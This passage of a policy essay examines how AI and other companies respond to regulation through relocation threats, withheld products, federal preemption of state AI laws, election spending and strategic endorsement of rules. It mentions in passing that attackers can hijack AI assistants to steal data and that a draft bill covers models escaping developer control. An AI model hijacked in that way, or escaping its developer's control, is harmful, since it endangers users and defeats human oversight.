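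On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. No court has decided whether the Garante was right about the violations. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that establishment is. Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The judge disagreed, partly because under that approach a court would have to examine the violations before it could tell which regulator had the power to examine them.

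Changing its legal domicile therefore saved OpenAI €15 million, while a similar change gained Philip Morris nothing. The results are little evidence of either company's motives, because the tribunal in the tobacco case considered why the company had moved, while the Rome court considered only when OpenAI had. OpenAI would very probably have opened in Ireland anyway, as Google, Meta and Apple all run their European businesses from there. The timing is still slightly awkward, because PPC Land points out that OpenAI incorporated its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach, though this was also six days before the Italian order.

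Less than a month after ChatGPT's return to Italy, Sam Altman talked about OpenAI leaving the EU, which was then drafting its AI Act. On 24 May 2023 he told journalists in London that the current draft would be "overregulating". He said OpenAI would comply if it could and "cease operating" there if it could not, according to Malay Mail (2023), and he spoke of "technical limits to what's possible". Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the law, responded the same week. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, DW reported.

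Altman's remark committed OpenAI to very little. It was conditional and named no date or product, and he had also said he'd heard that legislators would pull the draft back. Critics still treated it as a bluff that failed within two days. OpenAI's response in Italy is better evidence of how much it valued European users, because it changed its service within weeks of losing access to the country.

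### Models and features withheld from the EU

Since then, companies have more often kept particular products out of Europe than threatened to abandon it. In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images and sound as well as text, everywhere except the EU, where it blamed the "unpredictable nature" of regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). A text-only Llama model stayed available there, as The Decoder noted, and so did Facebook and Instagram. Meta's difficulty was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR rather than with the AI Act. It still planned to release the model in Britain, which has almost the same privacy law, and this suggests it objected more to how EU regulators might apply the law than to what the law required.

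Meta did follow through. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still barred people and companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models. Meta gave up little, because it gives the Llama models away and earns its money from advertising.

Apple has used delay more often than any other large company. In June 2024 it said that "regulatory uncertainties" would keep its new AI features from EU customers that year, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). It meant the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which obliges the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with theirs. The features reached European iPhones the next spring, about five months after American ones. In September 2025 Apple was holding back live translation for its AirPods headphones from EU customers and asking the EU to repeal the DMA. The European Commission flatly refused,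 Fortune (2025) reported. Live translation arrived in the EU that December, with the law still in place.

The largest dispute of this kind came in June 2026. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that a rebuilt version of its Siri assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple said the Commission's interpretation of the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control of their apps. It had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants work safely. The Commission rejected Apple's proposal to launch Siri AI at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

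The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's alone" and that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Apple and the Commission both mention the 18 months, but they disagree about whether Apple may launch its own assistant before competitors have the access it needs. During that time, no competing assistant would have had the same access to the iPhone.

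Apple's security argument has some substance. Researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI assistants and steal data, and a hijacked assistant that can read messages and buy things is dangerous. Apple offered Siri AI to Europeans on Macs, which hold just as many private messages but aren't subject to the DMA's duties for iPhones. This confirms that the DMA caused the delay, but it doesn't show whether Apple was concerned about hijacking, competitors or both, since Apple would have to admit competitors only on the iPhone and iPad. Apple could strengthen its case by letting independent researchers test the Trusted System Agent and publishing their findings.

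Other evidence slightly favours bargaining. According to MacRumors (2026), an EU official told reporters that Google's changes to Android had led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply, and contrasted this with Apple's approach. Android was already more open to outside software, so Google probably had less to change. By 1 July the Commission was describing a call with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, as "constructive". Europe accounted for nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, according to Euronext. Apple kept selling phones there, so it risked losing only customers who wanted the new Siri badly enough to buy something else.

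### How often regulation moves industry

Moving staff and equipment is the most expensive way to leave, and economists have decades of data on it from manufacturing. In 1995 Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence on environmental rules in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* and found little sign of large effects, though critics have long warned that strict rules would drive factories to "pollution havens", places with laxer ones.

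Many early studies could have missed an effect because they compared places at a single time. A region full of factories may adopt strict rules because it has so much pollution, so strict rules and heavy industry can appear together even if the rules are driving some factories away. Later studies followed changes over time and did find movement. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. Rema Hanna, in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), estimated that amendments to the Clean Air Act led affected American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5 percent and foreign output by about 9 percent.

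These effects are real, but they are far from a mass departure. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier gave two reasons. Pollution control is a small part of total costs in most industries, and the industries that spend the most on it also tend to be the hardest to move. None of these studies counted how many of the companies that threatened to leave did so, so they cannot show how often such threats are carried out. They do suggest that some investment will shift at the margin and most existing operations will stay.

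Frontier AI fits this pattern in some ways. Safety rules cost a developer little compared with chips and salaries, and skilled researchers are reluctant to move. New data centres are easier to relocate because they can go almost anywhere with enough electricity. But relocating may not help a developer escape regulation, because state AI laws such as New York's still apply if it keeps its customers. A cement plant that moves abroad, by contrast, escapes American emission limits and can still sell cement to Americans.

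### Warnings of an exodus from California

This distinction was central to the debate over SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight members of Congress from California warned Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. He was right that incorporating elsewhere would not avoid the bill, but he had no such answer to the threat of withholding models. A developer that withheld its models would have avoided the bill but lost one of its most valuable markets.

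In his letter, Kwon predicted that other people would leave but did not say that OpenAI would. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation. That was an action, though a small and easily reversed one, and the report relied on an anonymous source. Because of the veto, nobody had to follow through on any of these warnings.

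After Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, the frontier developers based in California stayed and published the frameworks it required. SB 53 was much milder, so this doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were empty. OpenAI also needed the approval of the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure as a more conventional company. In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its executives had discussed leaving California if he obstructed the restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans. When Bonta let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October, he announced that he had secured OpenAI's commitment to remain in the state, so the company evidently valued his approval more than being able to threaten to leave.

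A company can also move its headquarters to another state without moving most of the people who work there. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the social network X from San Francisco to Texas, blaming a California law about schools and gender identity. X closed its San Francisco office and sent the staff who worked there to San Jose and Palo Alto, also in California.

### Threats and actions compared

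Companies carried out their threats most readily when they could withdraw one part of their business and keep the rest. Meta, for example, blocked news in Canada and still kept its Canadian users. The main exception is Austin, where Uber and Lyft left the whole market, though it was only one of the hundreds of cities they served.

The cases in the table are famous disputes, chosen partly because their outcomes are known, and they leave out threats that companies made in private, so they are not a random sample. Counting how many threats companies carried out would also be misleading, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that makes a government back down, and the threat then looks empty.

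| Company, place and year | What it threatened or announced | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris, Australia, 2011 | No threat to leave | Moved shares to Hong Kong, kept selling | Tribunal dismissed its claim |
| Uber and Lyft, Austin, 2016 | To leave if they lost the vote | Left within days | Returned in May 2017 after Texas overrode the city |
| Uber, Houston, 2016 | That it might leave over fingerprinting | Stayed | Same state law removed the rule in 2017 |
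| Facebook, outside Europe and North America, 2018 | No threat | Moved 1.5 billion users' contracts to the US | Users lost access to the Irish regulator |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | To block news | Blocked it for about a week | Government amended the law |
| Meta, Canada, 2023 | To block news | Blocked it | Still blocked in November 2026, with talks under way |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | To remove news links | Kept them | Agreed to pay about C$100 million a year |
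| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | No threat | Went offline when ordered, then changed its service | Returned in 29 days; court later annulled the fine |
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | To cease operating if it could not comply | Stayed | Altman withdrew the remark in two days |
| Meta, EU, 2024 | To withhold multimodal models | Withheld them | Llama 4's licence kept the exclusion in 2025 |
| OpenAI, California, 2024 | That engineers and entrepreneurs would leave | Stayed | Governor vetoed SB 1047; OpenAI committed in 2025 to remain |
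| Apple, EU, 2026 | To withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads | Offered it on Macs only, apart from its headset | Talks with the Commission continuing in July 2026 |

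## Asking a higher government to override the rule

A company that can't escape a rule by leaving can ask a higher government to cancel it, which is called preemption. Texas overrode Austin's rules for Uber and Lyft after the companies lost there. Preemption is especially attractive to a company that faces many legislatures at once. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 20 percent chance of passing a strict AI law in a given year. If the states decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. A developer that offers the same model nationwide has to meet the strictest of these laws, so losing in one state may change how it works everywhere. If it persuades Congress to forbid such laws, it no longer has to win in every state.

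A company might therefore spend far more on a campaign in Washington than on a lawsuit against one state, although Congress could respond with a rule stricter than any state's. (The 20 percent figure is invented, and real states copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent.)

Asking for an override mainly shows that a company expects to do better in Congress than in the states. What it would put in place of the state rules reveals more about its attitude to safety. The table applies the four possibilities to Illinois's yearly outside audit.

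| Federal replacement | What happens to the Illinois audit |
|---|---|
| No federal rule | It ends, and nothing replaces it |
| Weaker ceiling | A less demanding check replaces it, and no state may ask for more |
| Equal standard | An equally demanding federal audit replaces it |
| Floor | It survives alongside a federal minimum |

A company that wants to avoid audits would prefer either of the first two. An equal standard should satisfy a company that objects only to dealing with several regulators.

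### Local smoking rules

In the 1980s and 1990s, American cities and counties restricted smoking in restaurants and workplaces faster than most states did. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the tobacco industry's trade association, told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995, "We could never win at the local level." Local campaigners knew the mayor and the councillors, and he was an outsider. Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, said in a 1994 presentation that the solution was state bills that preempted local rules, which would "shift the battle away from the community level back to the state legislatures".

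*Preemption in Tobacco Control* (Siegel, Carol and colleagues, 1997) described state preemption as the tobacco industry's chief strategy against local ordinances. By the late 1990s, about thirty states had limited local power over smoking, sales to minors or tobacco advertising. The state laws often set weak standards that local governments could not exceed. North Carolina's 1993 law required state-controlled buildings to set aside at least a fifth of their space for smokers, and it barred stricter new local rules after a three-month window. Local governments adopted dozens of rules before the window closed, so they clearly wanted more protection than the state offered.

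Philip Morris tried the same thing in California in 1994, when it led the funding for a ballot measure called the California Uniform Tobacco Control Act. The measure would have restricted smoking statewide but also cancelled stricter local ordinances and a new state law on smoke-free workplaces. About 71 percent of voters rejected it.

*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) compared states with and without preemption. States with preemption had fewer local ordinances, a smaller share of indoor workers in smoke-free workplaces, and less support for smoke-free policies among smokers. Legislatures were probably more willing to preempt where smoking was popular, and this may explain some of the gap even though the researchers adjusted for differences between states. Many of these laws also lasted. The Centers for Disease Control and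 Prevention counted 19 states that preempted local smoking rules in workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004, and 12 five years later.

The companies' argument for uniformity was weak because local smoking rules mostly applied to restaurants and employers, so a cigarette maker didn't have to do anything differently from one town to the next. It lost sales when people had fewer places to smoke, and Walls gave this as the reason for concern in the same presentation. AI developers have a better argument because they have to comply with the state laws themselves.

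### The 2016 reform of chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA little practical power over chemicals already on the market. After a court threw out most of its asbestos ban in 1991, the agency almost stopped trying to restrict such chemicals. States including California, Maine and Washington wrote their own rules. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association behind Responsible Care, came to support a stronger federal law that would also limit the states' power to regulate chemicals.

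In 2013, the council backed a bill that would have blocked new state restrictions on a chemical once the EPA classified it as low priority, even without a full assessment. State attorneys general objected, and Congress dropped that provision. The law Congress passed in 2016, which the council also supported, requires the EPA to evaluate the risks of existing chemicals without considering cost, and to restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk.

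While the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical, states may not adopt new restrictions on the uses it is studying, but this pause ends if the agency misses its deadline. If the EPA then finds those uses safe, or restricts them itself, its decision overrides state restrictions on them. States keep the restrictions they adopted before 22 April 2016, and they may still require companies to report and disclose.

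The results have been slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines. The agency finished its first ban under the new process, on the only type of asbestos still imported, in March 2024. In the meantime, Maine and Minnesota passed broad bans on PFAS in consumer products. The law overrode much less than its critics had feared, mainly because the EPA was slow to act.

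Companies can also weaken a federal standard after it passes. In 2017 Nancy Beck moved from the American Chemistry Council to a senior post at the EPA, where she helped rewrite the rules to let the agency leave some uses of a chemical out of its evaluations. An appeals court rejected part of that approach in 2019. The statute limits the damage by letting states keep their power over any use that the EPA leaves out.

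The council's support for the 2016 law is moderate evidence that its members would accept real federal duties in exchange for uniformity. They accepted a narrower override than the one they had first backed. Tobacco companies, by contrast, usually asked for replacements that required very little.

### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The first large attempt to override state AI laws offered no replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June and asked for a federal transparency rule instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

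The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes what followed. Executive Order 14365, signed that December, created the task force that later supported xAI in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The order did not replace the laws it targeted with any safety duties. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

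The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, welcomed the White House framework. Its president, Matt Schruers, also warned that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". The association thus asked for one national rule while keeping open the option to sue if that rule was too strict.

In December 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn outlined a different exchange. Her bill would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In return, developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Courts would gradually decide, over years, what counts as reasonable. The duty would not cover people who never used the model, who might be most of the victims of a catastrophe.

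Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. An expiry date limits how long weak federal rules can block stricter state ones, but three years is a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months.

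On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that uses "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. She has not released the revised bill's full text.

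The change came about two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links that win partly to voters' anger over data centres. The change therefore reflects who had bargaining power rather than a concession by the developers. It does provide a test of companies that praised the bill for its audits and incident reports, because the bill still includes both. If such a company withdraws its support now, it must have valued the limit on the states more.

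### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In an essay released with Anthropic's proposal for testing frontier models, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's policy plans. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

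The draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, but only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

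In return, the draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the Act and could prevent stronger rules later. The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness, since the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but under Anthropic's draft a state might have been unable to fix it.

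Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, responded within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints and criticises his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and come only with a "very strong federal standard". He said the draft already protected state whistleblower laws and liability under common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Anthropic called the override wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

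Cimino's reason for including an override at all was that some members of Congress won't vote for a safety law that doesn't limit the states. This is plausible, and a sincere company might accept limits on state laws to get duties that bind every developer. But companies usually open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic offered Congress weaker provisions than those in a bipartisan bill it already had in front of it. Mowshowitz concluded that the company was putting its business interests first, but it may instead have misjudged how much Congress was willing to pass.

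Anthropic's explanations have also shifted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the bill "represents the proposals" in Anthropic's published framework. Cimino then said that the company would revise the override to match that framework better. On 7 December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft is weaker evidence of his priorities, but it is still evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought the company would accept.

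A private draft is usually better evidence than a public statement, and this one counts against Anthropic's description of itself. However, the leak exposed only one company, and rivals may have circulated weaker proposals that never became public. The promised revision is less informative than the original draft, because a company that was only imitating a commitment to safety would also have revised the bill after such criticism.

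### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, have fought over AI regulation. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

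The rival network is tied to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards. It opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic's leaked draft paired an override with a standard that many safety advocates considered weak, so the company was funding one position while its lobbyists circulated a proposal close to the opposite.

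| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches with about $100 million |
| February 2026 | Leading the Future plans to spend $125 million during the year |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic gives Public First Action $20 million |
| 30 June 2026 | Public First Action says it has raised more than $80 million |
| 21 July 2026 | Anthropic gives it another $20 million |
| Late October 2026 | The two networks have spent $50.7 million on primary elections |
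| 5 November 2026 | AI super PACs have spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats; Leading the Future has just over $20 million left |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports the plan for $125 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the June total. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated the spending on primaries from federal records.

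About 42 percent of the money spent on primaries went to one contest, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and the rival network's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

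The $8.1 million spent against Bores makes more sense as a warning to other legislators than as a way to avoid the RAISE Act's penalties. Those penalties can't exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one, and defeating Bores couldn't repeal the act. Sledge describes the model, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, as building a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who favour regulation. The warning may have failed in this case, since the candidate who beat Bores also advocates AI safety, and nearly two dollars went to help Bores for every dollar spent against him.

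Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money is more likely to buy goodwill than to change the result. In the largest exception, two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but that count combines the two industries.

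Voters were also angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, so the losses don't show that they chose strict rules on catastrophic risk. The donors are better judged by how much they spent and whom they targeted than by who won.

### Whether executives' gifts count as company choices

News reports often attribute Brockman's gifts to OpenAI. For example, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI and a16z", the investment firm Andreessen and Horowitz founded. The table separates each developer's actions in its own name from those of people and groups connected to it.

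| Developer | In its own name | Connected people and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would accept an override only with a strong federal law; circulated the leaked draft; gave Public First Action $40 million | Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network |
| OpenAI | Asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation | The Brockmans and the founders of an investor, Andreessen Horowitz, fund Leading the Future |
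| Google | Asked the White House in March 2025 to override state rules on frontier AI | CCIA lobbies for an override |
| Meta | Has put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs for state elections | CCIA lobbies for an override |
| xAI | Has mainly sued individual states | Elon Musk spent heavily on Republican candidates |

Meta's spending is the easiest to interpret, because the company itself chose to pay. Brockman's gifts are direct evidence of what he wants. They are also indirect evidence about OpenAI, because a company's president influences its lobbying and release decisions. The same gifts from an equally rich engineer with no authority would be much weaker evidence about OpenAI.

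A company could also use its executives to hide its own spending. Federal law generally bars government contractors from giving to super PACs, so a developer with federal contracts may be unable to donate. In that case, the lack of a company donation is uninformative, and its executives' money is the obvious substitute. An observer could look for signs of coordination, such as company lobbyists asking for the same wording as the super PAC, or of real independence, such as the company opposing a candidate its president supports. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which criticized the results without disowning the goal.

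By the same reasoning, Amodei's $1 million is evidence that he favours stronger safeguards, though his gift is much smaller than Brockman's. The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) estimates that Musk spent far more than all the AI super PACs combined. His gifts are the hardest to interpret because he had many reasons to want a Republican Congress, so they are weak evidence of how xAI ranks AI safety.

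Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its donations can be used to influence any candidate's election, but a restricted gift can free other money for elections. Suppose an advocacy group has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a restricted gift of $20 million pays for the education, the group can spend all of the other donors' money on elections, twice what it had planned. The restriction limits election spending only if the group wouldn't otherwise have paid for the education. It is therefore reasonable to count both donations as support for Public First Action's whole programme, including the part that would bind Anthropic.

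### The case for one rulebook

A sincere company could have good reasons to want uniform rules. Because developers offer the same model everywhere, one state's legislature can in effect regulate people who have no vote there. The federal government has classified knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons that states lack, so it can test for some dangers better. State laws could also conflict. If one state required developers to publish certain security tests and another forbade it, no developer could obey both. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports doesn't conflict with California's 15-day deadline, because a developer can meet both by reporting within 72 hours.

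Even when state laws don't conflict, repeating paperwork for each state costs money. Because this cost is fixed, it takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. The companies with the most money to spend on overriding state laws therefore have the weakest grounds for complaining about it.

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few deal with catastrophic risk. The three that regulate frontier developers share most of their definitions, so the "patchwork" in this area is still small.

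The main argument against a federal ceiling is that it can freeze rules that turn out to be too weak. States can learn from one another's mistakes, as Illinois did when it added an outside audit to an approach that California had tried first. Congress rarely passes major technology laws and may not return to the subject for a decade.

### Proposals a sincere company could support

A company that cares about safety can support an override if, on each subject, the federal duties are at least as demanding as the state duties they replace. If a federal law overrides state audit requirements, it must require audits too, and requiring companies to publish test results isn't enough. The override should also start only when the federal rules take effect, and end if the regulator misses its deadlines, as the pause in the chemicals law does.

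| Proposal | What would replace the state rules | Could a sincere company support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Only if it believed that state laws made AI more dangerous |
| Executive Order 14365 | Nothing by itself | Only against particular laws that it thought harmful |
| Blackburn's duty of care | A general duty to protect users | Yes, with added duties on catastrophic risk |
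| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Federal disclosure, audits and incident reports, with limits on state additions | Yes, if the federal duties at least matched those of the states |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Disclosure, unlicensed evaluators and a narrow power to block models | Hard to justify while the FRONTIER Act was available |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Federal duties as a floor | Yes |

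A sincere company might still dislike the floor because it would still have to answer to several regulators. It could ask states to accept the federal filing wherever that filing meets their requirements, which would cut the paperwork without lowering any standard. If a company turns down that arrangement and keeps asking for a ceiling, duplicated paperwork was probably not its main complaint.

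## Supporting a rule after opposing it

A company that fails to block or override a rule may start to praise it. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, endorsed it late in the process, and in August 2026 asked the state to make it stricter. At least four explanations could account for such a change, and each predicts different behavior from the company afterward.

| Why the company now supports the rule | What it should do next |
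|---|---|
| It has changed its mind about the danger | Support similar rules elsewhere, including ones it could still stop |
| It has accepted that it lost | Obey, but oppose the rule again if repeal becomes possible |
| The rule costs its rivals more | Support the rule until its rivals catch up |
| It wants to weaken the next rule | Present this rule as the most that any government should ask for |

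The explanations can overlap. A company that has changed its mind may also be pleased that the rule costs its rivals more.

### When companies back regulation

In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) predicted a company's strategy from whether a rule would help or hurt its business and how much pressure for regulation it perceived. Under little pressure, a company that expects to lose from the rule opposes it, and one that expects to gain takes no part in the debate. Under strong pressure, the company that expects to gain supports the rule, and the one that expects to lose hedges, often by backing a mild version to prevent a harsh one.

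Suppose a strict law would cost a developer $50 million and has a 60 percent chance of passing if the developer simply opposes it. The expected cost is $30 million. If the developer instead endorses a milder bill that would cost it $10 million, the chance of the strict law falls to 10 percent, and otherwise the mild bill passes. The expected cost is now $14 million, so the developer endorses a rule that it would rather not have. (These numbers are invented.)

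Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, call this strategic support and warn that it can quickly turn back into opposition when the pressure fades. They contrast it with "sincere" support, meaning that the rule suits the company's business, so even a company that cares only about profit can be a sincere supporter. Laws sometimes create sincere support. After Germany required catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for limits on the same pollution across Europe, where their rivals did not yet bear the cost. AI developers have a weaker version of this motive because their main rivals already have to obey California's law, but they all save money if other states copy its text.

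Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) explains a company's support for a rule by comparing its costs with its competitors', as the theory of raising rivals' costs does. In the model, two companies offer money to a policymaker, who decides how strict a rule will be, and then they compete for customers. The company that can comply more cheaply supports the rule if its advantage wins it enough extra customers to outweigh its own costs.

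Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable-energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It soon found that the rule was a much heavier burden on competitors with older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. Kennard also studied lobbying on a climate bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009. Companies were more likely to lobby for it if their competitors faced high costs.

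However, low costs can result from earlier care. An audit will be cheaper for a developer that has spent years building a safety team than for a rival that hasn't, so Kennard's model predicts that the developer will support audits whatever its motive. Its earlier spending is then better evidence of its priorities than its support for audits, especially if the spending began before anyone expected a law.

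### DuPont and CFCs

CFCs are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and DuPont was the world's largest producer. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont responded on 30 June 1975 with an advertisement in *The New York Times*, quoted in Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont*. The company wrote that "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but this wording let DuPont decide which evidence was reputable.

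The company resisted regulation for most of the next decade. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how, in 1980, it helped organise an industry alliance against wider limits. The company also stopped funding research into substitutes once the pressure eased, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs in September 1986, the year after British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. Its own scientists had calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. DuPont also had commercial reasons, since CFCs were no longer very profitable. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them, but DuPont needed governments to create a market for them.

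In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the company stood by its 1975 promise but that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, although *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone dispute, notes that this depended on substitutes becoming available.

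The commercial case for substitutes hardly changed in those 20 days, so it can't explain the timing of DuPont's decision. The panel's report could have prompted it, either by convincing DuPont or by leading the company to expect stricter regulation. DuPont later described the decision as voluntary and based on the science, and one executive testified that nobody discussed its financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, arguing that DuPont had made its choice in 1986 and that the announcement only sped up a change already under way. One of DuPont's scientists also sat on the panel, so the company may have had some idea of the findings when Heckert wrote his letter.

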